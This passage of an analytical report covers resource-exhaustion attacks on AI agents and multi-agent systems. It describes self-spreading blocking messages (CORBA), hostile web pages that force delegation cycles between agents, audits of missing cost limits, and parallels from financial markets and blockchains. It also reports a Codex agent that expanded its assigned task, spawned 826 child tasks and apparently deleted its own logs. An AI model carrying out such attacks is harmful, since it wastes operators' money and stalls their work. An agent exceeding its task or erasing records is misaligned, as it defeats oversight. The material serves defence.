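| Ring | 85–98% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Tree | 57–92% | 4.9–7.6 |
| Star | 92–98% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Random links | 67–75% | 5.8–6.3 |

The star network, in which every agent connects to one central agent, did worst on both measures. Once the central agent accepts the message, every other agent is one step away. The cruder attack was much less effective in these networks, blocking between 32% and 82%.

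In another test, six agents talked freely, and the attack blocked nearly all of them within twenty turns. The 2025 version measures blocked agents and turns, but not tokens or money. A blocked agent that repeats a short sentence may cost very little per turn, but it no longer does its job.

The team also asked GPT-4o to monitor the conversations, and it caught the attack less than a quarter of the time. This is weaker evidence against monitoring than it seems, because the monitor's instructions were to look for violence, pornography and other safety hazards, but this attack's signature is repetition, which a simple counter could detect.

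### Newer models and fixed message formats

The four commercial models tested in *CORBA* (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are now old. The closest evidence on later models concerns forced cycles between two agents. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) built a team of web-browsing agents in which specialists could delegate to one another. The attacker controlled only some web pages, which led one agent to involve another and then led the second agent to hand the task back.

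In 36 runs per model, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50% with GPT-5.4 and never with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 recognised the trick in 92% of runs. It still disclosed its role in the team to the attacker's first page in every run except those with added safety instructions. Malla and Siby suspect that a subtler second step could exploit this disclosure.

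The safety instructions cut the success rate from 100% to 8% for Sonnet 4.5, from 83% to 67% for GPT-5.2, and from 58% to 42% for GPT-5.4. With twelve runs per setting, the two GPT drops amount to two runs each and could be chance. Turning on the framework's planning mode did not help. Malla and Siby conclude that defenders need fixed controls outside the model, which seems right given how much the results varied between models of similar age.

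A successful attack here crashed the run. CrewAI, the framework used, treats delegation as a tool call that stays open until the other agent replies. When the task was sent back to the first agent, that agent made a new call while its earlier one was still open, and the run ended with an error. The user lost the task, but the agents did not spend money indefinitely. In a framework that allows such cycles, the same attack might produce a long loop instead.

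This evidence shows that skill at ordinary tasks hasn't reliably protected models from being drawn into a cycle, but it doesn't show that a self-spreading message works on the models of late 2026.

*CORBA* also depends on free text. If agent B can send other agents only a supplier number, a date and one of four result codes, it can't pass on a hostile instruction, and the contagion should stop at the first agent. This is an inference, since the tests used open conversation. The protection fails if the format includes a comment field that the next agent reads. In the CrewAI delegations, for example, the call had a fixed structure, but the task inside it was ordinary prose.

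A fixed format does not limit the other routes by which overload spreads, because a valid message can still cause 85 runs or 64 retries, or use up a shared quota.

### Network features that limit the spread

A *hop limit* is a counter that travels with a task and falls by one each time an agent passes the task on. When it reaches zero, the host blocks any further passing. This cuts short an otherwise endless exchange between two agents. It doesn't restrict how many helpers each agent can call, so a limit of three still allows 85 runs if each agent calls four helpers and 820 if each calls nine. It also makes legitimate tasks fail if they need a fourth hop.

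The host has to keep the counter outside the text that the model reads and writes, or an agent could change it. The count must also carry over when an agent saves a task to a file or creates a scheduled job, as Flux did, because the next run may otherwise start a new count. Counting such jobs as further hops would prevent this, but it would also eventually stop some legitimate recurring work.

With *one-way links*, agents can assign work only to agents at lower levels, and results come back up. Delegation therefore can't loop back to an agent that has already handled the task. Google recommends this rule for ordinary services, partly because programs that call each other can each tie up their workers waiting for the other. But a helper that receives the wrong job can't pass it sideways to a better-suited colleague. It can return the job with a note about who should have it, much as Google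 has a server tell the caller to try a different server. This adds a step, which the parent agent can count.

Structured messages limit what agents can express. The supplier check included a request for B to "explain anything odd", which B cannot do with four result codes. One compromise is to send only the codes to other agents and keep the explanation for the person who reads the final report.

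A single coordinator can count every run, detect repetition and stop a whole job at once, which no agent in a chain can do. But it is also a bottleneck, and if it stalls, all the work stops. The star-network results in *CORBA* show how quickly an attack spreads when the centre is an ordinary language model that accepts hostile text. A coordinator that is a plain program that forwards tasks by fixed rules, without interpreting their text, would not be infected, although a flood of tasks could still overwhelm it.

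Dense links between agents may help defenders if the network has detectors. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) tested detectors against a different spreading attack. They blocked 97.4% of attacks in a mesh, where agents have many direct links, compared with 94.8% on average. They did less well in chains and rings. The paper suggests that the extra connections helped the detectors spot and contain the attack. Without detectors, the same connections would give an attack more paths, so a defender can't judge a network's safety from its shape alone.

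All these measures are easiest to apply when one organisation runs every agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish that case from agents that share agreed rules and from agents that meet on the open internet. A single organisation controls fewer of the measures in the second case, and fewer still in the third. A partner's host may drop or reset a hop counter, and the data firm cannot prevent this. The firm can still limit how many runs each incoming task may cause inside its own system, whatever hop count the task arrives with.

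## Deciding whether a deployment is exposed

An operator with many agents can decide which connections to protect first by examining each *link*, meaning any route by which one system creates work for another or uses up capacity the other needs. The data firm's agent B has at least four links. Strangers send it requests, the search service sends it results, customers receive its reports, and the firm's other agents draw on the same provider account.

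### Six questions for each link

1. Who can send input?
2. Who pays for processing it?
3. How widely can the cost of one input vary?
4. What capacity does the work share with other work?
5. What deadline applies?
6. What happens when the capacity runs out?

More people can often send input to an agent than are on its access list. An agent that opens a web page takes input from everyone who can edit that page. If it reads a supplier's email, it takes input from the supplier, the supplier's agent and anyone who has broken into either. The operator should also note whether it can block a sender and how easily that sender could return under another name.

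In an August 2026 Gradient Institute report for the Australian industry department, Reid and colleagues offer a way to sort the senders. They call the three settings mentioned earlier *singular governance* (one organisation runs every agent), *federated governance* (several organisations share agreed rules) and *open environments* (no central authority). They advise organisations to identify which setting they are in, choose controls that suit it, decide whether to deploy at all, and recognise the limits of their control.

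The framework's tiers apply to whole systems, but it's safer to apply them to each link, because one agent can read an internal database and a stranger's website in the same task. The framework also covers only failures that arise between two or more agents. A web page with no agent behind it can still exhaust an agent's resources, so an operator who used only this framework could miss that link.

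The second question is who pays, which also affects how soon anyone notices a problem. In the business software that *OverServe* describes, customers cause the model calls but the provider pays for them, so customers don't get a bill that could alert them. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports a theft from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The thieves used $600,000 worth of credits, and nobody realised for weeks. This may be partly because METR wasn't paying for the tokens.

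An operator can answer the third question by using the formula given earlier to compare the resources a typical input uses with the most that one task can use. Logs of honest use are enough to estimate the typical figure, but the maximum has to come from limits that the host enforces. If the host doesn't limit the number of calls, there is no maximum. A single hostile test is a poor substitute for this calculation because results can vary widely between runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated one attack eleven times on Llama 3.3 70B, and the standard deviation of the amplification factor was about three times the mean. With eleven runs, a spread that large is possible only if one run accounts for most of the total, so someone who had tried the attack once would probably have thought it harmless.

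Shared capacity includes quotas, worker threads, memory, disk space and reviewers' time, and it matters how soon each becomes free again. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, sort an agent's resources by when the agent releases them: after a single exchange, at the end of the session, or never. A per-request limit protects only resources the agent releases after every exchange. Even small, infrequent requests will eventually use up a resource that the agent never releases.

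The relevant deadline is when the person or system waiting for the agent needs its output. A trading system may need it within milliseconds, while a summary for tomorrow's meeting can be delayed by hours without harm. Review queues are harder to classify, because one late item may not matter but a growing backlog does.

For the last question, the operator needs to know whether the system stops, slows down, drops work, lets unchecked items through or keeps spending, and whether the limit acts in time. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports on Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant who had left an API key in a published project. Someone used the key to send more than 60,000 requests overnight, and the charges also exceeded a $1,400 spending cap.

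InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud records a model call in the activity log within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. A spending alert can therefore arrive after the money has been spent. A budget that only triggers such an alert should not count as a limit when deciding whether a deployment is exposed.

### A summariser and a purchasing agent

Suppose a company runs two agents on one provider account, at the earlier prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The first, a summariser, processes staff incident reports overnight. Staff submit the reports through a form that accepts at most 3,000 tokens, and the summariser makes one model call per report and uses no tools. The second, a purchasing agent, asks outside sellers for quotes, reads their free-text replies and sends follow-up questions.

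| Question | Summariser | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send input | Staff, through a fixed form | Any registered seller |
| Who pays | The company | The company |
| Typical cost of one report or seller | 1.5 cents | 5.6 cents |
| Highest cost of one report or seller | 2.25 cents | $4.71 |
| Shared capacity | Company's provider account | Company's provider account |
| Deadline | Next morning | One hour |
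| When capacity runs out | Reports wait | Agent takes the best offer it has read |

The summariser reads at most 5,000 tokens per report, including 2,000 tokens of instructions, and writes at most 500, which costs 2.25 cents. A typical report of 1,500 tokens with a 300-token summary costs 1.5 cents, so the worst case costs only one and a half times as much as the typical one.

The purchasing agent also starts with 2,000 tokens. It is allowed up to 20 calls per seller, and can read up to 5,000 tokens in each reply and write up to 2,000 tokens per call. At those limits it reads 1.37 million tokens and writes 40,000, for $4.71. A typical seller takes four calls, with 300-token questions and 500-token replies, and costs 5.6 cents. One hostile seller can therefore cost as much as 84 typical ones.

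With 40 sellers, one round can cost at most $188, compared with the normal $2.26, and the company could afford that. But if anyone can register as a seller, an attacker who creates 400 accounts can add as much as $1,884 to the cost of a round, and can reply with stock text that costs almost nothing to send.

The last two rows of the table may matter more than the money. If all 40 sellers pushed the agent to its limits, it would process about 56 million tokens. With a quota of a million tokens a minute, that would take 56 minutes, nearly the whole hour before the deadline. Even without running up a bill, a dishonest seller gains if the agent runs out of time before reading a rival's lower offer, because the agent then takes the best offer it has read. The company's answer to the sixth question therefore gives the seller a motive.

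The summariser is not entirely safe either. Its form is a low-risk link, since a faulty script that submitted 10,000 reports would cost up to $225. The account it shares with the purchasing agent is a more serious risk. If the summariser runs during that same hour, the provider may refuse its calls because the purchasing agent has used the quota.

A reasonable way to rank links is to multiply the most resources one input can use by the number of inputs a sender can get through in a day. A link with no limit on this total goes to the top. The operator should then move up any link where a delay would cause an important deadline to be missed or where one agent could starve another of resources. Here the link to outside sellers comes first, the shared account second and the staff form last.

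The company could change that order by redesigning the link. If sellers had to answer on a 200-token form and the agent made one call per seller, the highest cost per seller would fall from $4.71 to under 4 cents. But sellers could no longer suggest a substitute product or ask what the company meant, which may be the reason for using an agent.

### How often software lacks limits

Zhang and colleagues examined public code for tool servers, which offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, and for the transports that carry the messages. They looked for limits on total tokens, context growth, repeated tool calls and cost. In a random sample of 95 repositories that they audited in full, 17 had at least one verified limit. One had a limit on cost, and none had all four kinds.

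Seventeen out of 95 is 17.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 26.8%. No repository had all four kinds, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 3%.

The researchers also searched a larger set of 3,830 repositories for keywords that suggest a safeguard, then checked every match by hand. They confirmed safeguards in 71 repositories, or 1.9%. That figure is much too low to use as an estimate, because the search covered only a few files from each repository, typically one. It missed 16 of the 17 repositories in which the full audit found a safeguard.

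Even the full audit can't show how many working agents are unprotected, because it covered source code and would miss a limit that an operator sets when installing the software. The host may also enforce a limit that the tool server lacks. Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of the protocol's Python toolkit, who closed the report and replied that limiting what goes back into the model's context is the host application's job.

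Zhang and colleagues argue that the host should enforce these limits, but they audited tool servers. Their audit is good evidence that an operator shouldn't count on tool servers to limit themselves, though it is weak evidence about hosts.

The scan by Hou and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to the host. It found few uncapped loops, but this doesn't conflict with the audit, since a project can cap its loops and still have no limit on cost.

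Luo and colleagues tested complete agents instead. They built AgentDoS, a tool that searches an agent's code for operations that use memory or disk space, then sends the agent requests designed to exhaust those resources. It found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of the 20 widely used open-source agents they tested. Public vulnerability catalogues have assigned identifiers to 15 of them so far.

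An agent can have sensible limits and still be vulnerable. In one example, the agent limited each download to 30 seconds, or roughly 300 megabytes by the researchers' estimate, and limited the number of turns in a session. But it kept the files after the session ended and never checked the remaining disk space. A thousand sessions with one such download each would leave about 300 gigabytes on the disk.

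The attacker in these tests was a remote user with ordinary access to the agent's web interface. Many commercial agents require a login, run in containers with their own memory and disk limits, or delete their files when the container shuts down. Any of these could prevent some of the attacks. Luo and colleagues also chose agents that offer web services because such agents are especially exposed, so their result of 16 out of 20 isn't an estimate for agents in general.

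Fifteen of the 16 affected projects have more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, so companies may well have built products on some of them. Existing tests may not reveal the flaws. AgentFuzz, an earlier tool that looks for a different type of vulnerability, detected only three of the 36 flaws. A company that uses one of these agents should test its own installation with its own container limits in place, and check whether storage returns to normal afterwards.

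### Expensive incidents and their causes

The best-known recent case had no attacker. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, reported it in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* for a small company that runs its own agents. A global financial-services provider was using an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

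These figures work out to more than four calls a second, at roughly $3.30 a call. At $3 per million tokens, $3.30 would pay for reading 1.1 million tokens, far more than a ledger entry should need. So the calls probably used a much more expensive model or other paid cloud services, and a limit on model tokens alone might not have stopped them.

Churchill recommends a hard ceiling that the host checks before each paid call. A limit of 200 calls, for example, would have kept the bill to about $670. He also argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault, which seems too strong, because a tester who fed the agent damaged records could have found it. An attacker who could get a damaged record into the ledger might have caused the same loop, although nobody did so here.

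The agent also had direct read and write access to the internal billing databases, which spending limits alone would not have protected. If it had only been able to propose corrections, the loop would still have cost money, but the agent could not have written to live data.

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a larger bill, also without an attacker. It reports that an agent running on OpenAI's Codex was asked in July 2026 to check a user interface, expanded the job to include backend and release work, and started 826 child tasks. The estimated cost was $78,000, or about $94 per child task. The evidence is weaker than for the Mandiant case because the story comes from a small news site and the total is an estimate. If accurate, the story is an example of the fan-out described in the previous section.

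Agents can spend money on things other than models. In *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, Cross (2026) reports that an agent rented five large servers from Amazon for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, and Amazon later reduced it to $1,894. For such an agent, the answer to the third question has to include everything it can buy.

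Stolen keys account for some of the largest bills. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that charges in some of these cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day. These bills show how much an account can lose before somebody stops the charges, but not how often anyone tries to waste an agent's work.

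### Load from AI crawlers

Public websites have a related problem with crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, often to train AI models. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth for downloads of images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that took the most resources to serve.

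The difference arises because Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers. People mostly ask for those pages, while crawlers also read obscure ones, which have to come from the central data centres and use more resources. On Wikimedia's figures, a bot's page view was about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be resource-intensive. A site that counted only page views would have underestimated the load. An operator who counts an agent's incoming messages without checking how much work each one takes makes the same mistake.

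Most crawlers follow fixed rules and are not agents in the sense used here, and their operators want to collect pages without causing an outage. Their requests still put load on the website's servers, so some sites now make a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before they serve a page.

### Deliberate attacks outside the laboratory

None of these incidents is a documented case of one organisation's agent deliberately exhausting another's. The deliberate attacks on agents described in earlier sections were all tests by researchers. Such an attack may still have happened, and the victim might not have recognised it, because the attacked agent may still return the right answer and the bill may look like the result of a bug. A company that finds a bug has little reason to publish it.

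To tell the two apart, the operator needs a record of what the agent read just before its costs rose. In the Codex case, the agent reportedly deleted most of its own logs. The operator should store incoming text and call records where the agent cannot change or delete them, and keep them at least until the bill for that period arrives.

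## Protecting trading systems from floods and costly messages

Financial markets have the longest record of automated systems overloading one another, and people in the industry have argued for years about whether the senders did it deliberately. Nearly all of that record concerns programs that follow fixed rules. Language models have only recently begun to place trades, so most advice about protecting them has to be inferred from what happened to the older programs.

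### Quote stuffing

On an electronic exchange, a trader posts an order to buy or sell at a stated price and can usually cancel it at any time. The exchange must process every order and cancellation, and it publishes many of them on a data feed that other traders' programs read. In *quote stuffing*, a trader sends and cancels large numbers of orders it doesn't expect to trade on, to make everyone else process them. If one program sends 5,000 messages in a second and 200 firms read the feed, those firms process a million messages in total. The sender can recognize and skip its own orders, so it may notice a real price change slightly before its rivals.

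*Quote Stuffing* (Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness, 2016) examined short, intense spikes in quoting on US exchanges and how trading conditions changed during them. Over 74% of listed securities had at least one such spike in 2010. During the spikes, traders placed and cancelled substantially more orders, and the orders were smaller and lasted less time. The affected stocks were harder and more expensive to trade, and their prices were more volatile in the short term.

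The 74% figure sounds more alarming than it is, because a stock with one burst in the year counts the same as a stock with a burst every day. The link with worse trading conditions is also hard to interpret, because news can set off a rush of orders and make prices volatile at the same time, even when no one is trying to slow others down.

In *High-Frequency Quoting*, Hasbrouck modelled how traders' delays interact with rapidly changing quotes. He estimated that traders with delays longer than 800 milliseconds did worse than faster ones by 1.8 basis points, or about $180 on a $1 million trade. This estimate covers losses from being slow when quotes change rapidly for any reason, so it doesn't measure the harm from quote stuffing.

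Hasbrouck's paper also explains why intent is hard to prove. It finds that rapid quoting is more likely to come from competition than from one trader stuffing the feed. Two programs undercut each other in tiny steps until one jumps back to a worse price, and the cycle repeats. Each program cancels its old order at every step, so an investigator who saw only the messages would find thousands of cancelled orders and no trades, just as with deliberate stuffing.

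US futures law bans *spoofing*, which means bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade happens, so a prosecutor has to show that intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation puts more weight on effects. Its examples of manipulation include orders that disrupt or delay a trading system, or overload the order book, if they also give misleading signals or push the price to an abnormal level. An exchange can't wait for intent or effects to be established if it wants to keep running, so it has to limit messages from everyone.

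### How bots stopped Solana

Solana is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers, called *validators*, maintain without a central operator. Validators take turns as leader, collecting transactions into blocks that the others vote on. On 14 September 2021, a project called Grape Protocol opened a first-come-first-served token sale at noon UTC, and bots raced to buy. Twelve minutes later, the network stopped finalising blocks. It was down for 17 hours, but nobody lost funds.

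Jump Crypto's *Reflections on Solana's Sept 14 Outage* (2021), an account by engineers who helped to restart the network, reports that some validators received more than 300,000 transactions a second. Several features of the software made this worse:

- One bot's transactions locked 18 accounts, including a program that handles tokens for the whole network. Other transactions that used these accounts then had to run one at a time.
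- Leaders forwarded their surplus transactions to the next leader, who was already receiving the bots' traffic directly.
- Servers and wallets retried failed transactions automatically.
- The validators' votes had to pass through the same clogged pipeline as everything else, so the network could no longer agree on its own state.

The Solana Foundation's *9-14 Network Outage Initial Overview* (2021) adds that the queue of forwarded transactions had no size limit and grew until many validators ran out of memory. The foundation called the cause "in effect, a denial of service attack". Jump Crypto thought the bots had probably carried it out unwittingly, since each was only trying to win the sale.

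The flood was also foreseeable. Another token launch had briefly slowed the network a few weeks earlier, and a software release with improvements was almost ready. According to Jump Crypto, nobody asked the organisers to wait for the release because everyone assumed somebody else had.

The engineers then limited forwarding, gave votes priority, let applications adjust their retries, and stopped transactions from locking shared programs. The network stalled again seven months later, on 30 April 2022, when bots competed for newly issued NFTs (digital collectibles) that went to whoever asked first. The Solana Foundation's *04-30-22 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report and Mitigation* (2022) reports traffic of 6 million transactions a second, and more than 100 gigabits a second at individual nodes. Validators ran out of memory and crashed, and block production took seven hours to resume. The foundation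 found no evidence of an attack.

According to the foundation, the network kept working this time until requests reached 100 times the September level. Jump Crypto's peak figure for September implies a ratio closer to 20, but it excludes transactions that machines dropped before counting them. Either way, the September repairs had helped, but they had not addressed the reason for sending so many transactions.

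### Whether the later repairs worked

Solana then replaced its method of receiving transactions with QUIC, a protocol that lets a validator limit each connection. It also divided the leader's capacity by *stake*, the money that validators put up to take part. Under the foundation's plan, a validator with 0.5% of the stake can get at least 0.5% of the packets to the leader, however much everyone else sends. Users could also now pay an extra fee to have an urgent transaction processed first.

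The makers of the NFT sale program added their own charge. A bot lost 0.01 SOL (Solana's currency) for certain kinds of invalid attempt, such as trying to buy before the sale opened or after everything had sold. If a successful purchase earns a profit of 1 SOL, a hundred charged attempts cancel it out. *A Complete History of Solana Outages*, published by Helius, a company that sells Solana infrastructure, reports that bots lost over 426 SOL in the first few days and that the spam then stopped. That is about 42,600 charged attempts, a tiny number compared with 6 million a second. This kind of charge applies only to attempts that the network runs, so the network must also limit connections before that stage.

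Helius counts seven outages over five years and attributes two of them, in September 2021 and April 2022, to floods of spam. Software bugs caused the other five, and one of those bugs also produced a flood. In February 2023 a validator's forwarding service malfunctioned and sent out an enormous block, which overwhelmed the filters meant to discard duplicates. The network kept forwarding the same data and was down for almost 19 hours. Limits on what outsiders may send don't prevent floods like this one, which come from trusted machines.

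EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (October 2026) cites a study by Fidelity researchers that found no reported major outage on Solana since February 2024. The Solana Foundation says the network stayed up through the heavy load of January 2025. The repairs seem to have prevented total stoppages, although general software improvements must deserve part of the credit.

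Solana's defences haven't stopped the spam. Solimano's *"Bots Spam Better Than Humans" Leading To Transaction Failures On Solana* reports that more than 75% of non-vote transactions failed on 4 April 2024, and that bots created over half of that day's transactions. Many of the failed transactions were probably speculative attempts to profit from price differences, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of ordinary payments failed. But The Block's *Solana developers rally to combat network congestion* describes congestion that month that could affect users, and planned repairs to the QUIC software. *A Technical Assessment of Solana Protocol Opportunities and Current Progress*, by RockawayX, an investor in the field, calls the stake-based system a partial fix because validators other than the leader still receive and process many duplicate packets.

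### Work that never gets paid for on Ethereum

Ethereum, another blockchain, charges for computation. Every operation in a transaction uses a set amount of "gas", which the sender pays for. This makes attackers pay for the work they cause, but only if the transaction enters a block. A validator often has to run a transaction to find out whether it can be included, and if it can't, the sender pays nothing for that work. Running a transaction in advance like this is called executing it *speculatively*.

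In *Speculative Denial-of-Service Attacks In Ethereum* (2024), Yaish, Qin and colleagues built transactions that take a lot of computation only for validators that will reject them. For example, some validators refuse transactions that touch addresses under US sanctions, but they have to run a transaction to find out whether it does. The same transaction takes other validators little computation. A companion attack pushed honest transactions out of the *mempool*, the waiting area from which validators fill their blocks.

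On a private test network, the two attacks together made victims produce empty blocks, at an expected cost to the attacker of $376. A single transaction of the new type cost $5.30, compared with $6,741 for an older attack that used up the same share of a block's capacity but whose transactions did enter the block. More hardware helped the victim little. Blocking a machine running 8 threads (parallel streams of work) took 80 transactions, and blocking a larger one running 128 took only 140.

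A firm that assembles blocks could also attack its competitors for profit, stopping them from including profitable transactions so it can keep those for itself, much as a quote stuffer gains by slowing other traders.

Yaish and colleagues gave their code to the Ethereum Foundation and to Flashbots, a company that makes widely used block-building software, and both paid them bounties. The paper's proposed remedies all have drawbacks. Senders could declare every address that a transaction will touch and pay for the work done until it touches one not on the list, but accurate lists are hard to write. Validators could choose transactions at random instead of by fee, but they would lose revenue. Allowing each account only one waiting transaction would inconvenience honest users and stop only some of the attacks.

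Ethereum's developers had already repaired earlier weaknesses by raising the price of some underpriced operations in 2021 and tightening the mempool rules in March 2023. The newer mempool attack works on software with those tighter rules. *Understanding Ethereum Mempool Security under Asymmetric DoS by Symbolized Stateful Fuzzing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated tester that found more mempool flaws in major Ethereum programs. *Denial-of-Service against Multi-Round Transaction Simulation* (2026) examines a related problem in programs that simulate a transaction several times before accepting it. The individual repairs worked against the attacks they addressed, but the general weakness remains.

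Some traders make their Ethereum nodes easier to attack by skipping the usual checks on incoming transactions in order to pass them on faster. In *Blockchain Economic Denial of Sustainability Attack*, Tsuchiya, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker could amplify the network traffic at such a node by a factor of 3,600. The operator pays for most of that extra traffic.

Agents that answer strangers' requests also work before they know whether anyone will pay. The Ethereum research suggests that they should first run the checks that need little computation, then ask the sender to commit to something before they start the work that needs a lot. This is an inference from one kind of system to another, but the economics look the same in both.

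### What market rules limit

Conventional exchanges rely on several controls at once, because each one leaves a gap.

| Control | What it limits | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Message throttle | Messages per second from one firm | A flood spread over many firms or a long time |
| Order-to-trade ratio | Orders per completed trade | A short burst from a firm that trades a lot |
| Pre-trade checks | Price, size, duplicates and credit | Many small, valid orders |
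| Excess-message fees | Profit from useless orders | A sender to whom disruption is worth the fee |
| Kill switch | All of a firm's open orders | Incoming messages and the cost of reading them |

In the EU, technical standards under MiFID II, the main law on financial markets, have applied since January 2018. They require trading venues to limit the number of orders each member can send per second and to have capacity for at least twice the highest message rate of the previous five years. Doubling capacity would have been far too little for Solana, where the second flood was at least 20 times the size of the first. A capacity rule like this therefore depends on the limit on incoming orders.

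Venues also have to calculate each member's ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions, by number and by volume, and set a maximum. The ratio by number is total orders divided by total transactions, minus one. If the maximum is 100, a firm that makes 1,000 trades in a day may send 101,000 orders that day. If its ordinary business needs 20,000, it could send the other 81,000 within a few seconds without breaching the ratio, and only the throttle would stop it.

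The EU standards also require trading firms themselves to cap their outgoing messages and to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, an ability usually called a *kill switch*. Another control counts how many times a strategy has run and, at a set number, disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The same counter on tool calls would have stopped the accounting agent described earlier long before its 15,000th call.

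The EU amended MiFID II in 2024, so a firm should take its limits from the current consolidated text of the standards rather than from a summary.

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the 2010 US rule on market access, applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. Before an order goes out, the broker's system must reject it if it would exceed a credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it appears to duplicate another. The rule doesn't set a general ceiling on messages per second. The controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions. Limits on agents should also be outside the agent's control, because if a language model can raise its own trading limit, a hostile message may be able to get it to do so.

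Exchanges have charged for excess messages since at least 2005, when the London Stock Exchange introduced a surcharge based on orders per trade. Euronext followed in 2007, and several others, including Deutsche Börse, in 2012. A fee is a good deterrent for traders who send useless orders out of carelessness or for a small profit, but it does little against someone who would gain more from the disruption than they pay in fees.

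All these rules address the danger from orders a firm sends, and none limits how much text a trading agent reads or how long it thinks.

### What language models change

A language model is slower and more expensive to run than a fixed-rule program, which can process a price update in millionths of a second at almost no cost. Suppose each update is 200 tokens long and a busy feed carries 10,000 a second. At $3 per million tokens, a model reading the feed would cost $6 a second, or $21,600 an hour, even without an attack. A fixed-rule program should therefore read the feed and pass the model a short summary. If the model reads 2,500 tokens every ten seconds, including its instructions, the cost is $2.70 an hour, and a quote stuffer can't raise it by sending more orders.

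This protection works because market data is numerical and a simple program can condense it. News articles, company filings and messages from counterparties are harder to condense because they have to be read, and reading them is probably the main reason to use a language model for trading. An exchange also knows which member sent each order, whereas anyone can put text on a web page. If many trading agents read the same page, one piece of hostile text could slow all of them at once, just as flooding a data feed slows all its subscribers. The older record contains no direct test of this, because fixed-rule bots can't be drawn into thinking at length about an article.

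A message that slows an agent down can make it miss a deadline, which can cost far more than the extra tokens. Suppose a seller offers a buyer's agent 50,000 shares at $20.00 each, two cents below the price elsewhere, and the offer is valid for 10 seconds. The agent normally decides in 2 seconds, but this offer comes with a long puzzle, and the agent takes 40 seconds. By then the offer has expired, and the buyer has lost a saving of $1,000.

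The extra 38 seconds of reasoning cost about 6 cents at 100 tokens a second and $15 per million tokens. A delay of this size is plausible, because in the tests described earlier a decoy problem made o1 do extra reasoning that would take 66 seconds at the same speed. However, nobody ran those tests on a trading agent.

The damage grows if the agent handles offers one at a time. If a similar offer arrives every 10 seconds, three more expire while the agent is still working on the puzzle, and the total loss is $4,000. If the host stops every decision after 8 seconds, the agent misses only the poisoned offer and is free when the next one arrives.

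FINOS's *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls*, an entry in a threat catalogue from a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends rate limits and alerts on unusual spending. Both are sensible, but 6 cents won't set off a spending alert. A trading agent also needs a time limit for each decision, and the host should check the offer's expiry time against the clock just before sending the order. Otherwise, a late decision might lead to a trade at a different price.

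The agent's default action at the time limit also matters. Doing nothing is usually right for a new purchase, but it may be wrong when the agent holds a falling asset and needs to sell. An attacker who can trigger the time limit at will could then keep it from selling. The firm can guard against this by placing a simple protective order at the exchange in advance, which works without the model. For purchases, the host can take the price, quantity and expiry time from fixed fields and leave the seller's free text for later. This only suits standard products, because the agent will miss anything important in the text, such as a condition on the sale.

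### Who lets agents trade

Retail customers can already connect language models to real trading accounts. In June 2026, the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched a service that lets a customer's agent trade cryptocurrencies and derivatives. The agent can trade in an isolated portfolio or in the customer's main account. At launch, Coinbase promised that customers would "soon" be able to set a maximum trade size and a spending limit.

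In *Coinbase Now Lets AI Agents Trade in Your Crypto Account*, Daodu (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok could place real trades on Coinbase by October, and argues that the safeguards leave most of the risk with the customer. In November, CoinLab's *Coinbase adds ChatGPT trading with customer approval for each order* (2026) described a ChatGPT plugin that lets eligible US customers trade cryptocurrencies and shares, but only after they approve each order.

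The volume of this trading is unclear. Coinbase's launch post gives no user numbers, and EconoTimes' *Armstrong Says Agentic Finance Could Shape Finance's Future* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, still called the field early-stage in November.

Some large banks are instead restricting or planning to restrict agents' access. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there, although customers can still give certain providers read-only access. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting access until it has worked out who is liable for payments that an agent authorises, and that JPMorgan Chase also plans to block agents. *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking them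 too.

The banks say they are worried about unauthorised access, disputed payments and agents that act without instructions. They don't mention overload, so these restrictions aren't evidence that agents have been flooding banks. Mills does report that some agents have contacted call centres, which would take up staff time. The restrictions also concern customers' accounts, so they don't show how much banks use language models on their own trading desks.

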